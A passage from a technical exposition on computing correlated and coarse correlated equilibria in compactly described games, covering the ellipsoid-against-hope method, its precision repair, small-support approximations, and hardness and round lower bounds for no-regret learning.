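| Symmetric | Own action and how many others choose each action, by the same rule for everyone | 3,575 |
| Polymatrix | The sum of separate two-player games against each of the others | 2,250 |
| Graphical, two neighbours each | Own action and the actions of two neighbours | 1,250 |

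Congestion games, introduced earlier, also have short descriptions. A game's structure directly helps learning rules if it makes expected payoffs easy to calculate. In a polymatrix game, an action's expected payoff is the sum of its expected payoffs against each opponent. In a graphical game, we only need to consider the neighbours' actions. In a congestion game, we can calculate the probability of each possible number of users on a road by adding one player at a time.

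The linear program still has a variable for every pure profile, so it does not shrink in the same way. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, avoided this problem by working with the constraints instead. They studied CEs, but the method is simpler for CCEs.

Give each fixed action a′ of each player i a weight y(i, a′) ≥ 0, and define the weighted gain at a pure profile s as

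Σ y(i, a′) · [uᵢ(a′, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)],

where the sum runs over all players and actions. By linear duality, a game can lack a CCE only if some choice of weights makes the weighted gain positive at every profile. No weights can do this. Given any weights, let each player choose actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. The fixed actions, averaged with these probabilities, earn exactly what the player's own mixed strategy earns, so the expected weighted gain is zero. It therefore cannot be positive at every profile.

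Papadimitriou and Roughgarden search for the impossible weights anyway, which they call running the ellipsoid algorithm "against hope". The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that must contain suitable weights if there are any. At each step it tests the weights at the centre. The product distribution just described shows that these weights fail, and the algorithm uses it to cut the ellipsoid and enclose what remains in a smaller one. After polynomially many steps, the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution.

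The product distributions found along the way are then enough to rule out all weights. By duality again, some mixture of them is a CCE, and a small linear program with one variable per product distribution finds it. For a CE, each step must compute the stationary distribution of a Markov chain, as in Blum and Mansour's learning rule.

### A problem with precision

*Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm* (Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2010) showed that this method can fail to find an exact equilibrium. It gives a symmetric three-player game with two actions per player in which the only CE that is a mixture of symmetric product distributions has irrational probabilities. CEs and CCEs are the same when each player has only two actions, so the example applies to both. The original algorithm works with rational numbers and produces symmetric distributions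 in a symmetric game, so it can never output this equilibrium exactly. The original analysis of precision was wrong because a cut based on a product distribution combines many of the original constraints and can need more digits than any of them, which invalidates the usual rule for deciding when the ellipsoid is small enough.

Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2010), in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, repaired the method by replacing each product distribution with a pure profile. They fix the players' actions one at a time, choosing actions that do not raise the expected weighted gain. Such an action always exists because the current expectation is an average over the player's actions. The process ends at a pure profile whose weighted gain is zero or less, so each cut is one of the original constraints and causes no extra loss of precision. The resulting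 CE is exact, has rational probabilities and uses at most nm(m − 1) + 1 profiles.

Exact equilibria of games with short descriptions can be found in polynomial time, provided that expected payoffs are easy to calculate. But Jiang and Leyton-Brown's bound on the number of steps grows as the sixth power of nm², and in the example that power is about 2 × 10¹⁴. They note that their estimates could be improved, since they aimed only to prove polynomial time. For moderate accuracy, learning is more practical.

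### Short lists of profiles

An exact CCE on nm + 1 profiles generally needs unequal probabilities. Babichenko and colleagues asked how long a list of pure profiles must be if each entry gets the same probability. Draw k profiles independently from an exact CCE. By the same argument as for sampled actions, the probability that some fixed action gains a player ε or more on the list is at most nm · exp(−ε²k/2). This is below 1 if

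k > 2 ln(nm)/ε²,

so at least one list of k profiles is then an ε-CCE.

With 100 players, 100 actions each and an error of 0.1, the sampling bound is 1,843 profiles, while the bound for exact equilibria is 10,001. With 10 players, 5 actions each and the same error, the sampling bound is 783 and the exact bound is only 51. Sampling gives the smaller bound only when nm is large compared with 1/ε². For any fixed ε, *Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria* (2013) gives polynomial-time algorithms for finding an ε-CCE on order log(nm) profiles.

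The same calculation gives the number of independent draws an outside observer needs to tell whether an unknown joint distribution is an exact CCE or has a gap above 0.1. With 10 players and 5 actions each, about 6,800 draws give 99% confidence, even though there are nearly ten million action profiles.

The list has to grow with ln m, but Babichenko and colleagues left open whether it has to grow with the number of players. They considered many pairs of players, each pair playing matching pennies. A short list sampled from the Nash equilibrium will probably have some player choosing the same side every time, so a sampled list must get longer as pairs are added. But a planner could list the four profiles of matching pennies and have every pair play the same profile at each entry. This four-entry list is an exact CCE for any number of pairs.

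### Finding a better equilibrium

When a game is given as a full payoff table, the linear program finds the best CCE as easily as any other. This is often not true when the game is given by a short description. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved that finding the best CE is NP-hard for polymatrix, congestion and general graphical games. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would let us solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

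Barman and Ligett (2015) proved in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* that, in games with short descriptions, it is NP-hard even to decide whether any CCE has a higher total payoff than the worst one.

They start from a game in which it is NP-hard to tell whether some pure profile has a total payoff of at least V, and give each player an extra action, opting out. The payoffs are then:

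| Who opts out | Each player who opts out | Each player who stays in |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | An equal share of the original total payoff |
| One player | V/n | 0 |
| Two or more | e/n | 0 |

Here e is less than V and at least V/n. Everybody opting out is a Nash equilibrium with a total payoff of e. No CCE can have a lower total payoff, because each player can secure e/n by opting out.

Suppose some CCE has a total above e. It must sometimes draw a profile in which nobody opts out, since all other profiles have a total of at most e. In a profile where somebody opts out, switching to always opting out never lowers a player's payoff. The CCE condition therefore requires that opting out not raise any player's average payoff over the profiles where everyone stays in. Opting out there would earn each player V/n, so the average total payoff of those profiles must be at least V, and at least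 one of them must have a total of at least V. Conversely, if the original game has a profile with a total of at least V, the best such profile is a Nash equilibrium of the new game and has a total above e. Deciding whether a better CCE exists is therefore as hard as the original problem. The difference in quality can be large, since the best CCE can be n times as good as the worst.

The hardness result extends to approximate equilibria. It is hard, even for randomised algorithms, to decide whether some 1/(2n³)-CCE has a total payoff at least 1 + 1/n times that of the worst CCE. Hedge reaches an error of 1/(2n³) within a polynomial number of rounds, about 2n⁶ ln m. Players can therefore find an equilibrium of this accuracy quickly, but they have no general guarantee that it will be better than the worst CCE. This is consistent with smoothness bounds, which also apply to the worst CCE.

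The problem is easier in some classes of games. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden show how to find the best CE in symmetric games and in graphical games whose network is close to a tree. *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2011) gives a broader condition. Barman and Ligett find nearly optimal approximate equilibria in aggregative games, where a player's payoff depends on their own action and a short summary of everyone's actions, such as total output in a market. Their algorithm builds a list of pure profiles, at each step adding one with a high total payoff and low gains from the deviations that are most profitable across the profiles already listed. The algorithm needs a planner who chooses everyone's actions, which independent learners do not have.

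### Lower bounds on the number of rounds

After T rounds, average play is a mixture of T product distributions. If no polynomial-time algorithm can find such a mixture that is good enough, then players with polynomial-time learning rules cannot reach one in T rounds, even if they know the whole game and coordinate. With T = 1, the problem is to find a Nash equilibrium, which researchers believe takes more than polynomial time. In a two-player game where player 1 has m actions, m product distributions are enough to represent any joint distribution if the weights can be unequal. We pair each action a of player 1 with the distribution of player 2's actions when player 1 plays a.

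Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024) proved in *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* that, for any constant δ > 0, it is NP-hard in two-player games to find a mixture of m^(1−δ) product distributions that is an approximate CCE and has nearly the highest total payoff possible for such a mixture. The errors allowed in the equilibrium condition and in the total payoff both shrink as an inverse power of m.

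The proof turns a network into a game. Each player names a node. Both earn 1/2 if they name the same node or two linked nodes, plus a tiny bonus if they name the same one. A player can instead set a trap at a node, which wins k/2 from an opponent who names it. If each player earns about 1/2, neither can name any node with a probability much above 1/k, because the other would earn more by setting a trap there. The players must spread their choices over about k nodes, and they earn the most if those nodes form a clique, meaning that all of them are linked to one another.

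With T product distributions, the players can divide a clique of k nodes into T equal parts and use one part in each distribution. They then choose the same node, and collect the bonus, more often. We can extract a clique of about k/T nodes from a nearly optimal mixture, so a fast way to find such mixtures would also find a clique whose size is within a factor of 2T of the largest. Zuckerman proved in 2007 that even such a rough approximation is NP-hard.

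This does not contradict the fast rates, because rules with constant regret reach some CCE, with no guarantee about its total payoff. The construction also uses errors below 1/(3,000k⁷), for which even the proven bounds for 1/T rules require far more than m rounds. For larger errors, Anagnostides and colleagues rely on a different assumption, that finding a clique hidden in a random network takes more than polynomial time. Under that assumption, nearly optimal mixtures of a constant number of product distributions are hard to find even with a small constant error.

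Without the condition on total payoff, it was still open in 2024 whether finding an approximate CCE in a normal-form game is hard even for T = 2. *Computational Lower Bounds for Regret Minimization in Normal-Form Games* (2024) rules out a large family of algorithms for finding CEs of this kind, but says that its argument does not seem to apply to CCEs.

### Games in tree form

Such a result exists for games in which players move in sequence, like poker. We can describe these games by a tree of possible moves. In the corresponding normal-form game, each action is a complete plan for every situation the player might face, and the number of plans can be exponential in the size of the tree.

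Anagnostides, Kalavasis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria*, proved that if the players' calculations in each round take time polynomial in the number of nodes N, then in some games they need at least

2^((log₂ N)^(1/2 − o(1)))

rounds to get average regret below a certain constant. The term o(1) vanishes as N grows. The proof assumes that finding Nash equilibria in the worst case takes nearly exponential time, and it requires at least three players.

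The game tree repeats a hard two-player game about (log T)/ε² times. If average play is a mixture of T product distributions, a deviating player can watch the early repetitions, work out which of the T distributions is in use, and play a best reply for the rest of the game. This deviation is a plan fixed in advance, so it must be unprofitable even in a CCE. It is unprofitable only if one of the T distributions contains an approximate Nash equilibrium of the hard game, and finding one takes too long.

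Players can run Hedge and Optimistic Hedge efficiently on such trees, so the result also limits these rules in normal-form games with m actions. For any step size, some games require at least 2^((log₂ log₂ m)^(1/2 − o(1))) rounds to reach some constant error. With 2^1,000,000 plans per player, this is about 22 rounds if we ignore the o(1) term, while Hedge's guarantee requires about 350,000/ε² rounds to reach error ε. The lower bound is far below the known upper bounds. It describes how the number of rounds grows with the size of the game at a fixed error, while the 1/T rates describe how the error falls with T in a fixed game.

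No computational lower bound of this kind can exist for two-player zero-sum games, because players who know the game can compute a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time and play it from the first round with zero regret.
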